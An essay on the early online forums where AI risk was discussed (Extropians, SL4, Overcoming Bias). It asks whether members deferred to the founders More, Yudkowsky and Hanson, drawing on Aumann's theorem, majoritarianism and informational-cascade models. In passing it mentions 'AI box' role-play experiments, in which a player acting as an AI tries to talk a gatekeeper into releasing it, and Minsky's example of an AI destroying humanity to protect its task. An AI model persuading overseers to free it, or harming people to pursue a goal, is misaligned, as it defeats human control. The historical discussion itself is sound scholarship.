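# How deference to founders shaped early AI safety mailing list discourse

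## The three forums, their founders and what survives of them

Before universities and companies employed people to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, much of the argument about those dangers took place on three internet forums. The Extropians mailing list began in the early 1990s under Max More. Eliezer Yudkowsky started a second mailing list, SL4, in 2000, and Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Each founder was also among the leading writers on his forum and had powers there that ordinary members lacked. This raises the question of whether members deferred to the founders, adopting beliefs or holding them more firmly because a founder held them. Most of the messages survive, so it is possible to check.

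### The ideas under discussion

The members' common subject was superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. They disagreed about how it would arrive. In a hard takeoff, which some members later called FOOM, AI rises from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, the rise is gradual and society has time to adjust. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had spread the idea of a coming technological "Singularity", used both phrases in September 1998, in a discussion that Hanson organised on the Extropians list. Vinge thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

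Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then designing a system called Webmind, later linked people's expectations about a hard takeoff to their views of how AI research works, in a passage quoted in Hibbard (2003), *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He said that people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely were counting on a radical insight in AI design, after which one particular system would improve itself, while the others expected researchers to approach true AI gradually.

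If the takeoff is hard, the goals of the first system may determine everything that follows, and its designers get no second attempt. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals are and remain good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features that he thought would produce one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an example of the kind of failure Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. An AI given a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering with its work. Yudkowsky (2000) passed the example on to the Extropians list in *Re: "friendly AI" research*, adding that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far".

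Yudkowsky signed that message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Members usually called it "SIAI". He had co-founded the nonprofit in July 2000, and it later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The Extropians list

More was president of the Extropy Institute and editor of its magazine, *Extropy*. The Observer (1995) described him as a 30-year-old from Bristol and the "prime mover" of a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They opposed what they saw as gloom about finite resources, and hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. AI was one of their many interests, along with cryonics, nanotechnology, space and politics.

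More (1999) recalled in *Re: Nextropians* that the institute's mailing list started "in 1991 or 1992". Members emailed the list's address, and a program forwarded each message to every subscriber. A newcomer's message arrived in the same form as More's, but readers may not have given it the same weight.

One of the few records from the early years is *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, a set of statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list. In a slow week, 21 people posted 24 messages. An address at the University of Southern California under the name "more" accounted for 18% of the text, the largest share, but nobody sent more than two messages. Wilson joked that the list had become quieter since a member named Tim left. Because the week was so quiet, these figures are poor evidence of who usually dominated the list.

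Several people who became important later were already writing there in the 1990s. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, went on to found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Hal Finney was a programmer and cryptographer who wrote long, even-tempered messages in which he pressed other members to say exactly what they were claiming. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started his own list in January 1998 to discuss the view that all possible worlds are real. Hanson had spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley in 1998, and later became an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky, who had written the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, was an ordinary member of this list.

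In 1998, Hanson made an early attempt to organise the list's thinking around a single authority by asking members to concentrate on Vinge's version of the Singularity. He complained that everyone had a different version in mind and that none got enough criticism to make progress. Members mostly went on discussing their own. When Vinge himself replied that his concept left the form of the future open, Hanson conceded that the plan had failed. This is only one thread, but the forum does not seem to have deferred readily to whoever was most famous.

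The old list eventually ran into technical trouble, and its members restarted it on a new platform as extropy-chat. A poster who used both, in a comment on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, considered extropy-chat the same list in practically every sense.

### SL4

Yudkowsky first tried to start a forum in April 1999, ten months before SL4, when he invited Extropians to join a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. In the charter, which he posted in full in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the Extropians list the parent of the new one and complained that it had too little practical discussion, too few members with resources, and too many poor posts. He would approve each applicant himself. He ruled out debate on ethics and on whether a given future was desirable in principle,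 and referred anyone who wanted such a debate back to the Extropians. He also wrote that he had "no authority over other Singularitarians" and that his idea of the list was only one opinion.

That September, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how institutes like More's had found their first funders and volunteers. Within a year he had a new mailing list and an institute.

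The first SL4 message dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas by how far they went beyond what people were used to. The list ran at first on a free commercial service, and a credit card advertisement appears beneath Greg A's (2000) reply to a newspaper story about possible human extinction. By April 2001 anyone could read the archive on the web, and Arctic Fox (2001) directed an Extropian to it for discussions of open-source AI and how the institute should handle the press.

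By October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel were trading comments on Friendly AI there. Goertzel imagined an AI that grew more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that designers should prepare for one anyway. The second request was reasonable because Goertzel could agree to the precaution without changing his mind about the likely speed.

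Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore were two later critics on SL4. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had set out his own approach to safe AI in a book. Loosemore taught mathematics, physics and cognitive neuroscience to undergraduates and later wrote a paper with Goertzel. Yudkowsky banned him from the list in 2006.

SL4 expected more of its members than the Extropians list did. Yudkowsky explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Its web page recommended the chat room as "sometimes newbie-friendly". The two communities were still close. They shared a server, and SL4's page noted considerable overlap between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropy Institute's.

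One member described the period more than twenty years later in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and the member "was eventually convinced", though others never were. He also recalls concluding that he and his fellow members were "all too stupid to help", and struggling so much with basic probability in one exchange that Yudkowsky, frustrated, wrote a guide to the subject. So he remembers being persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments, but also ranking himself far below Yudkowsky. The memoir's details are weak evidence, since he admits to gaps in his memory, such as when the Singularity Institute began.

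SL4 faded as discussion moved elsewhere. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) reached the list only because a member copied it from the newer site LessWrong. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing SL4. The response was muted, so he sent a second email showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active, then raised the matter on LessWrong itself.

Former members there were fond of the list but saw its faults. One remembered Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring a hostile AI, and Justin Corwin's reports on the "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The subscriber who wanted to close the list complained of endless repetition, a member who kept misunderstanding basic computer science, and too little moderation. Another participant commented on Overcoming Bias instead because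 he thought many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

Nobody in that exchange complained of a domineering founder. But the participants had followed Yudkowsky to his next site, and members who left SL4 because of him were less likely to be there.

### Overcoming Bias

Hanson published the first posts on Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006. Three days later, the blog post *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) named Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the people behind it. The subject had changed more than the people involved. Overcoming Bias was about errors of human judgment, such as overconfidence and wishful thinking, and AI came up as one topic on which people might make them.

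Writers also reached readers differently on Overcoming Bias, a blog hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute. The blog's founding post said that anyone could comment on most posts but that the editors would choose who could write them. People who wanted to contribute sent Hanson an essay. In *Contributors: Be Half Accessible*, Hanson called the result a cross between a group blog and "a conversation among experts". An objection that would have gone to every SL4 subscriber as a separate email now usually appeared as a comment under the post it criticised.

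An early version of the site named 21 contributors, but only eight people had written ten or more posts when the housekeeping notice *Misc Meta* listed them. They included Bostrom, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. In late 2008 they argued with each other at length on the blog about hard takeoff.

In November 2008 the Overcoming Bias editors asked readers in *Whither OB?* what should become of the blog. One reader suggested some form of community editorship, and another wanted to keep the standards for guest posts. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its starting material, and members could vote on one another's comments. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Three co-bloggers joined him in 2012, and a year later he was writing it alone again.

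### What each founder controlled

Of the three founders, More had the loosest hold on his list. He led the institute that ran it and could delegate the suspension of members, but the list had no single project, and a member could reject his views on AI without challenging the institute's purpose.

Yudkowsky both ran SL4 and was the main researcher in the programme that the list spent much of its time discussing. Anyone on the list who thought the Friendly AI plan was mistaken had to say so to Yudkowsky, who had written it and could remove them. This gave him an unusual amount of what might be called idea authority, the power to set a group's terms and standard examples whether or not members accept his conclusions. Members did not necessarily defer to him. Goertzel, for example, had his own AI project and did not need the institute's approval, and he continued to disagree.

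Overcoming Bias had two dominant writers, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about takeoff, so a reader inclined to defer on that subject had to choose between them. The two did not have equal standing in every setting. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book's opening page introduced Hanson by his academic positions and Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI".

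### The archives and their gaps

The largest gap in what survives is at the start of the Extropians list. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a member that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. When Yudkowsky learned of this in 1999, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, saying he had practically all of it himself and believed at least a couple of others did too. The early messages may still exist in private hands.

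The record is good from mid-1996. Dai hosts an index of the old Extropians list, and Boyd Kane has built a searchable version from some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. The public archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, begins roughly a year and a half after Dai's index stops. With extropy-chat included, Kane's collection comes to 256,000 messages over twenty years.

The SL4 archive survives largely because members worried about losing it. During the 2011 discussion Dai offered to move it somewhere permanent, but his own copy went back only to 2002, and Yudkowsky had not answered his request some years earlier for the original files. Another member had already copied the website, guessing that it would be gone by 2030. Dai's mirror, which dates from July 2013, includes messages from the list's first months. Some participants also kept their own records of particular arguments.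 Hibbard's *SIAI critique* reproduces his objections with links to the institute's response, and Hanson put fifteen selected posts from the Vinge discussion on his university page. These records are convenient, but one of the disputants chose what to include in each, so the full list is better evidence wherever it exists.

Even a complete archive leaves out the many things people wrote privately. Posts to the Singularitarians list were semi-confidential unless the sender marked them public. In October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel put off their fuller argument until Yudkowsky had read the newly released design documents for Webmind and Goertzel had read a section on Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had not yet published. Yudkowsky, Hanson and a third editor, "Nick", revised the plans for LessWrong among themselves. For a time Yudkowsky signed his emails with a disclaimer that he was not "telling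 you everything I think I know". Members may have used private email to answer objections they seemed to ignore, or agreed in public while telling only friends about their doubts.

Silent readers are even harder to recover because the archives identify only the people who posted. A subscriber who read for a year, found the founder unconvincing and left would not appear in them. Neither would an applicant whom Yudkowsky turned away in 1999 or an essayist whom Hanson declined to publish. This limits what agreement on the lists can prove. If most of the people posting to SL4 in 2003 expected a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky may have persuaded them with arguments, they may have deferred to him, or people who expected a soft takeoff may have seen little reason to join.

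## What deference is and when it is reasonable

Deference means holding a belief, or holding it more firmly, because a particular person holds it. An SL4 member who expected a hard takeoff because Yudkowsky did was deferring, but one who was convinced by Yudkowsky's reasons was not, even if he would never have thought of them himself. If a reader would have been less confident had a stranger sent the same message, the difference is due to deference.

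Most real cases mix deference with independent judgment. The SL4 member whose memoir describes being won over by Yudkowsky had probably weighed some steps of the argument and taken others on trust. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga calls the extreme case treating an adviser as a "guru", which roughly means believing whatever you expect she would believe if she also had your evidence. Even someone with a guru has a reason to speak up, because the guru may not know what he knows, so a list member who raised an objection in the archive may still have been deferring.

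Bob Seidensticker described a simple form of deference on SL4 in May 2006, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*. He wrote that members of the public who encounter a confident prediction think "this person knows more than I do, so what choice do I have". He was worried about popular futurists, not about SL4. But he asked Yudkowsky what "we" should do about the problem, which may itself have been deference or just a normal way to continue the conversation. Yudkowsky answered that he could not fix popular futurism.

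### Signs of deference in an archive

Members can repeat a founder's views without deferring to him. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists four familiar reasons why people behave alike. The group may punish deviants, people may benefit from doing what others do, they may simply like to conform, or early members may explain their reasons to later ones. Each has a rough counterpart on a mailing list. A moderator can silence a view, a member can join a founder's project because that is where the work is, members can hide a disagreement out of politeness, and a good argument can persuade many people at once.

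| What is happening | What it might look like | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | A member cites the founder's name in place of a reason, or changes his view soon after the founder does | The name may be shorthand for an argument everyone has read, or both people may have reacted to the same news |
| Agreement after weighing the argument | He restates the argument in his own words, applies it to a new case or rejects one step of it | He may have adopted the view on trust and learned the reasons afterwards |
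| Work on the founder's agenda | He writes code, gives money or studies a problem that the founder posed | He may doubt the founder's forecasts and still think the project worth trying |
| Politeness | He softens an objection or drops it | He may have changed his mind, or run out of time |
| Obedience to a moderator | He stops posting on a subject after a warning and takes it up on another list | The thread may have been ending anyway |

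The best evidence of whether members deferred to a founder would come from a case where he reversed his position. Members who had weighed the original arguments should respond at different speeds, and some should keep their old view. If most of them switched within days and gave no reasons, deference would be the more likely explanation, though the argument that changed the founder's mind may have persuaded them too.

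Politeness and deference are easy to confuse because both produce mild messages. In a summary of Yudkowsky's early essays, the LessWrong user steven0461 distinguished proper humility from "social modesty", which can serve as an excuse for not trying. A member who opens with "I'm no expert" and then rejects the founder's conclusion sounds modest but isn't deferring to the founder.

### Aumann's theorem and honest disagreement

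Several members had their own theories of when to adopt another person's opinion. Much of their debate started from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns Bayesians, ideal reasoners who begin with probabilities (their "priors") and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If two Bayesians have the same priors, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

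Two people's estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the idea with a puzzle in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. A teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy and asks each child whether his own is. Neither can tell. But each then reasons that if his own forehead were clean, the other child would have known the answer at once. When the teacher asks again, both say yes. Each child learns from the other's failure to answer, and you can learn in much the same way from a person who hears your view and still disagrees.

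*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) explains the theorem with John and Mary, who see a car speed away and disagree about its age. Suppose it is common knowledge that John estimates X years and Mary estimates Y, and let C be the set of all possible worlds consistent with their common knowledge. John may have different private reasons in different parts of C, but his estimate is X throughout. If he knew only that the real world was in C, he would have to average his estimates across C, which would still give X. By the same reasoning, if Mary knew only that, she would estimate Y. They would then have the same information and the same priors, so their estimates would have to match, which means X = Y.

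The result also holds under more realistic assumptions. John and Mary need not be certain that the other is honest. If each gives only a small probability to lying or mishearing, the gap between their estimates must also be small. They can have many biases, provided that some part of each mind treats its own first impressions as data and tries to correct them. A related result is that neither should be able to predict which way the other will differ next, though real people are predictable in this way. If John says the car is six years old, Mary says three, and Mary can reliably guess that John's next figure will be above three, John is not making full use of what Mary told him.

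The weak point is the assumption of common priors, because two Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson accept that theorists have not settled which differences in priors are rational, so they ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others. People criticise a manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified subordinates. Yet in one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson infer that most disagreement comes from people's built-in belief that they reason better than others. They consider such disagreement dishonest in the sense that people condemn this belief in everyone else. They also argue that if Mary thinks she could as easily have ended up with John's prior and John with hers, she has no good reason to prefer her own.

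One can accept the theorem without accepting the conclusion. Cowen and Hanson admit that even academics who accept that disagreement is irrational go on disagreeing with one another. Cowen and Hanson take this as evidence that people are not fundamentally trying to believe what is true. It could equally be evidence that ideal Bayesians are a poor model for people who can neither list their priors nor be sure they have understood each other.

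The paper is part of the forums' own history, since its first version dates from 2001 and it includes thanks to Bostrom, Dai, Finney, McCluskey and Yudkowsky for comments. Cowen and Hanson say they know of no pairs of people who have stopped disagreeing on topics where self-flattery matters, with the possible exception of "cult-like or fan-like relationships". Ideal truth-seekers would end up agreeing, but so would a founder and his fans, so a reader of the archives cannot tell the two apart by agreement alone. Cowen and Hanson also observe that people often look down on those who agree too easily, which gave a deferential member a motive to supply reasons for a belief he had taken on trust.

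The theorem alone does not imply that anyone should defer to a founder. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give more weight to what Mary saw. But they first have to agree on who sees better, and forum members often disagreed about their relative ability.

### Modesty and the majority

In *The Modesty Argument* (2006), Yudkowsky set out a practical rule that he thought people were drawing from Aumann's theorem, and which he rejected. Its steps are roughly these:

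1. You and another person disagree about a simple question of fact. You have exchanged reasons, and both of you know that you still disagree.
2. Each of you thinks the other is the one reasoning badly. Since both of you have this impression, neither can rely on it.
3. If you both move to the average of your probabilities, your average accuracy improves.
4. So each of you should move toward the other until you agree.

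The third step is a mathematical fact. Suppose you give a true statement a probability of 90% and your opponent gives it 10%. A standard scoring method takes the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, and scores closer to zero are better. You score −0.11 and he scores −2.30, an average of −1.20. If you both move to 50%, you both score −0.69. The pair's average score has improved, but you have become less accurate.

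Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but denied that it settled what an individual should believe. If he and a creationist agreed to put the probability of natural selection at 50%, their combined score would improve, but the creationist would be the one to benefit, and Yudkowsky would learn nothing about biology. He also thought that the rule got Aumann's theorem backwards. Bayesians who try to be accurate end up agreeing, but it does not follow that people who try to agree will end up accurate. Five people could draw matching maps of a city without looking at it, and the maps would still be inaccurate.

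Yudkowsky thought the second step fails because the two sides are often not in the same position. His example was a Verizon customer who went through five levels of support staff without finding anyone who understood the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents. The customer had no reason to doubt his arithmetic. Yudkowsky also imagined the first real superintelligence. Nearly everyone before it who had believed himself superintelligent was deluded, so under the rule it would have to conclude that it probably was too. He admitted that he could not fully explain when one may set modesty aside, and he judged each case individually.

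Hanson replied in the comments that one side is sometimes obviously right, but that this left out the hard part of knowing when you are in such a case. He argued that the impression of being obviously right is unreliable and that people form it far too quickly. He thought Verizon was probably right in most of its disputes with customers, and that the story had spread because it was unusual. A commenter called Carl answered that people often have independent evidence of who reasons better, such as test scores or a record of other dubious beliefs. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not resolve the matter.

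Finney found a flaw in the wording. Two people each see one of two hidden coins and report the probability that both are heads. If each sees heads, each reports 50%. But either would have reported zero after seeing tails, so both can now conclude that the probability is 100%. Both are right to move away from the other's estimate. Yudkowsky responded by narrowing the opening sentence of his post to human beings with common knowledge of their disagreement. This is a small case of uptake, in which a founder visibly changed what he had written because of an objection. Finney was still not satisfied, and Yudkowsky invited him and Hanson to state the position properly themselves.

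Modesty is a poor defence of one-sided deference, because it would require Yudkowsky to shift his view toward a dissenting member's just as much as the member shifted toward his.

Finney offered his own theory the following March in *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007), proposing that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment. He started from the premises that people are biased, that overconfidence is among their strongest biases, and that they are bad at seeing their own biases. He pictured opinions on a question as a bell curve, with the truth somewhat to one side of the peak. Only people whose opinions lie between the peak and a point equally far beyond the truth do better than the average, and they always make up less than half of the curve. So a person who does not know where he stands on the curve should expect to gain by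 adopting the average, and should depart from it only for very strong reasons.

The geometry depends on the curve being symmetrical. If a few people hold extreme views, they can pull the average so far that most people would do better to ignore it. The result also depends on which average is used, a question Hanson raised in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*. If one person puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. A geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is about 9%.

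Another objection is that most people are not majoritarians, so following the majority seems to mean rejecting the doctrine. Finney answered that people do follow the crowd on many practical matters, whatever they say about thinking for themselves. He added that overconfidence was unlikely to have led him to a doctrine of distrusting his own opinions. One blogger, writing the same day in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), doubted that Finney entirely believed it.

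On SL4, majoritarianism would have worked against deference to the founder, because a member who took humanity's average opinion as his default would have started by doubting much of what the list discussed. *Common sense as a prior*, a later proposal, avoids some of this doubt by giving more weight to an elite than to humanity as a whole, but anyone using it has to decide who counts as the elite.

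Rolf Nelson had pointed out that there was no good name for the belief a person would have held if he had not deferred to everyone else. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) thought this belief was arguably more helpful to know than the one held after deferring, for both majoritarians and others. If ten members each report 70% after deferring to the same founder, a reader may mistake one opinion for ten. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the later habit of distinguishing "impressions" from "beliefs" to Finney's post.

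### When an argument makes authority irrelevant

Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of authority was to look at the argument. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he compared an expert's opinion to an indirect sign of something that one can sometimes inspect directly. Suppose a sprinkler runs only at night, for a tenth of the night, and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% whether or not you also know that it is night, so knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day.

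He thought arguments and experts were related in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is evidence of the truth because it suggests that such arguments exist. Once you have the full argument, the expert's belief adds nothing. With H for the claim:

P(H | argument, authority) = P(H | argument)

The equation holds only if "argument" means everything relevant in the argument, correctly understood. A reader who can judge the argument only roughly has just an impression of it, and an impression does not screen off authority. Suppose a claim is true exactly when the argument for it is sound. A founder's arguments are sound 80% of the time and a stranger's 50% of the time. A reader notices half of all flawed arguments and never objects to a sound one. Out of 100 arguments from the founder, he finds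 no fault in 90, of which 80 (89%) are sound. Out of 100 from the stranger, he finds no fault in 75, of which 50 (67%) are sound. So even when he finds no fault in either person's argument, he should trust the founder's more.

If he could catch 95% of flawed arguments, the figures would be about 99% and 95%. If he could catch them all, knowing that an argument came from the founder would not help him judge it.

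Yudkowsky acknowledged limits of this kind. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. His *Hug the Query* illustrates the principle with Lord Kelvin, who was a greater authority than the Wright brothers. Kelvin's standing would matter much less to someone who could follow the brothers' calculations, and hardly at all to someone who watched the plane fly.

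Hanson objected that people rarely give full technical arguments to an audience able to follow them, and that the arguments someone presents are often a small part of what convinced him. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. In the comments, he made an exception for global warming. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that a person who tried to check the evidence himself would do even worse than one who tried to decide which authority to trust.

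The question of how fast an AI takeoff would be seems more like global warming than like the Wright brothers' calculations, which people could check by watching the plane fly. The arguments about takeoff drew on evolution, economics, computer hardware and the nature of intelligence, and in 2003 nobody could check them by observation. Members therefore had some excuse for relying on a founder whom they thought a better judge, but the same difficulty made it hard to tell whether he was. A founder could show that he understood probability theory by explaining it well, but he had no comparable record of predicting how AI would develop.

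### A founder and a hundred members

Deference can be bad for a group even when it is the best choice for each member. Suppose a forum with one founder and 100 members is considering a yes-or-no question, and both answers start out equally likely. The founder's own judgment is right 70% of the time, each member's is right 60% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

Consider a member whose evidence points to "no" when the founder has said "yes". The founder's opinion favours "yes" by odds of 7 to 3. The member's own evidence favours "no" by 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds for "yes" gives

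7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9

so "yes" is still the better bet, by 14 to 9, or about 61%. The member should follow the founder. So should every other member, and if they all do, the forum as a whole is right 70% of the time.

If instead all 101 people had voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On average, nearly 61 of them would vote correctly, and the number would rarely fall below the 51 needed for a majority.

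The founder's judgment in this example is worth only slightly more than the judgments of two members combined. If two members compare notes and find that their evidence points against him, the odds for "yes" fall to 28 to 27. If three do, the odds become 81 to 56 against him. A very small part of the forum has all the knowledge needed to correct the founder, but nobody can use it if each member keeps contrary evidence private and reports only that he agrees.

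A forum can lose most of the benefit even when only some of its members defer. If 50 members defer and the other 50 vote independently, the founder and his followers have 51 of the 101 votes, so the forum can do no better than he does. If only 20 defer, the majority is right about 79% of the time.

A member can avoid the loss without believing anything unreasonable. Using Finney's distinction, he can say that his own evidence points to "no" but that he would bet on "yes" because the founder does. Readers can then take his evidence into account, and he still makes the best bet available to him.

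When a member disagrees with a founder who is right 70% of the time, deferring is reasonable only if the member is right less often than the founder. If members think the founder is right 70% of the time but he is right only 55% of the time, those who are right more often than he is will do worse by following him than by relying on their own judgment.

### Why agreement can stop carrying information

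In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, people choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on his own evidence. His choice then gives those after him no new information, so they face the same decision and make the same choice. Economists still use this definition, for instance in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025).

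The founder in the example starts a cascade as soon as he speaks. The first member agrees with him regardless of what the member's own evidence shows. The second member knows this, so he learns nothing from the first member's agreement and also follows the founder. The hundredth member sees that 99 members have agreed with the founder, but he still has only the founder's evidence and his own. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a first mover a "fashion leader". He needs to be only slightly more accurate than the others. If he were right 61% of the time and everyone else 60%, they would all still follow him.

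A cascade can form without a founder. Take a forum of equals who are each right 60% of the time and who post their conclusions in turn. The first reports what his own evidence suggests. The second agrees if his evidence matches and flips a coin if it does not. If the first two agree, the third does best to join them even when his own evidence disagrees, and so does everyone after him. If they differ, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again. For members who are right with probability p, the chance that they end in the correct cascade is

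p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

which is about 63% when p is 60%. So when members can see only one another's conclusions, a founder who is right 70% of the time improves the forum, and one who is right 61% of the time makes it slightly worse. Either way the result is far below 98%. Most of the loss comes from evidence that nobody shares, and a forum without a founder would lose much of it too.

A little stubbornness helps, raising the 63% to about 69% if members who are exactly torn go with their own evidence instead of flipping a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar benefit from overconfidence. A person who overrates his own evidence is more likely to act on it and so reveal it to others. By that reasoning, an argumentative member who trusted himself too much could still have been useful to SL4.

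The order in which people speak also matters. The 2021 review mentions the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where junior judges voted first so that senior judges would not sway them. On Overcoming Bias the order was nearly the opposite, since readers commented after seeing the founder's conclusion. On a mailing list anyone could start a thread, though members often knew the founder's view from earlier threads.

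Unlike people in the basic model, forum members could post their reasons. If everyone can see everyone else's evidence, the group's opinion approaches the truth as the evidence accumulates. A cascade also becomes less likely when people can express small changes in belief. A member who writes that his confidence has fallen from 80% to 70% reveals a doubt that "I still agree" would hide. But many subscribers wrote nothing, and those who did write may have given only part of what convinced them, as Hanson noted.

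Cascades are also fragile, since they rest on the evidence of very few people. In the basic model, a public fact can be enough to make the next person think for himself again, even if it is less informative than a single member's private evidence. By contrast, conformity that comes from punishment or a wish to fit in tends to grow firmer as more people join. This difference provides a rough test for the archives. If a forum's consensus collapsed after one modest piece of new evidence, members had probably been following one another. A simple cascade would not explain a consensus that survived strong public evidence against it, though good arguments, loyalty or moderation might.

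### Shared reading

The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumption that people make their mistakes independently, which can be false even when nobody defers to anyone. Suppose 20 of the 100 members form their opinions from the same essay, which is right 60% of the time. Each of them is as reliable as before, but all 20 are now right or wrong together. The other 80 and the founder still judge independently. The majority is now right only about 74% of the time, because when the essay is wrong, 20 votes are already on the wrong side. If 50 members rely on the essay, the majority is right about 60% of the time, no better than a single member and worse than the founder.

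This is an extreme case, since people who read the same essay do not all draw the same conclusion. Clearer Thinking, a website about decision-making, notes that crowds do best when their members are diverse and independent, but that some structured discussion can improve a group's average judgment even though it makes members' opinions less independent. SL4 members who read one another's arguments presumably corrected some mistakes they would have made alone.

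People who had learned about takeoff from the same few essays by Vinge and Yudkowsky could have shared an error even if each of them reasoned carefully and gave no weight to either man's reputation. In the archive, each would appear to have evaluated the argument independently.

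## Authority over terms, required reading and who counts as informed

The people who wrote the forums' best-known essays also supplied many of the words that members used to argue about those essays. Their idea authority extended to what members were expected to read, and it affected even members who disagreed with them. A member who considers Friendly AI impossible still has to write "Friendly AI" to make clear what he is rejecting, and readers may expect him to have read Yudkowsky's account of it before they take his objection seriously. This is not deference, because he doesn't have to accept any belief on Yudkowsky's word.

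In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) disputed the book's gloomier forecasts but credited Yudkowsky with having stated all of its big ideas earlier. He also recalled hearing many times at the Singularity Institute, in its first years, that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to solve the problem of Friendly AI. The people who said this were probably deferring to Yudkowsky, but Goertzel was recalling informal conversations from long before and had a competing project.

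### Where the terms came from

SL4 took its name from Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels, but he did not control how people used the scale. In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list suggested that New Agers scored as high as Extropians and lacked only the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that the levels measured what people could take in stride, not what they knew about, and placed New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them. He admitted that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people. He accepted "the sovereignty of the audience" on such matters and said he should probably revise the document.

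The scale could still affect how a group heard an objection. In a notice titled *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, told readers they had probably found their level when lower ones seemed boring and higher ones looked "flaky". By that test, a person who calls level-four ideas flaky reveals only his own level, so nobody needs to ask for his reasons. The institute called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", roughly the deliberate spreading of ideas, and proposed careful wording as a way to move people up it, though it said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

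"Friendly AI" spread further. In March 2002 Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to describe the goals of Novamente, the AI system that Goertzel was then designing. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, responded with a draft section of his own book, headed "Friendly AI". He later put the word in the title of a paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which credits the term to Yudkowsky and complains that nobody had specified exactly what it meant. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.)

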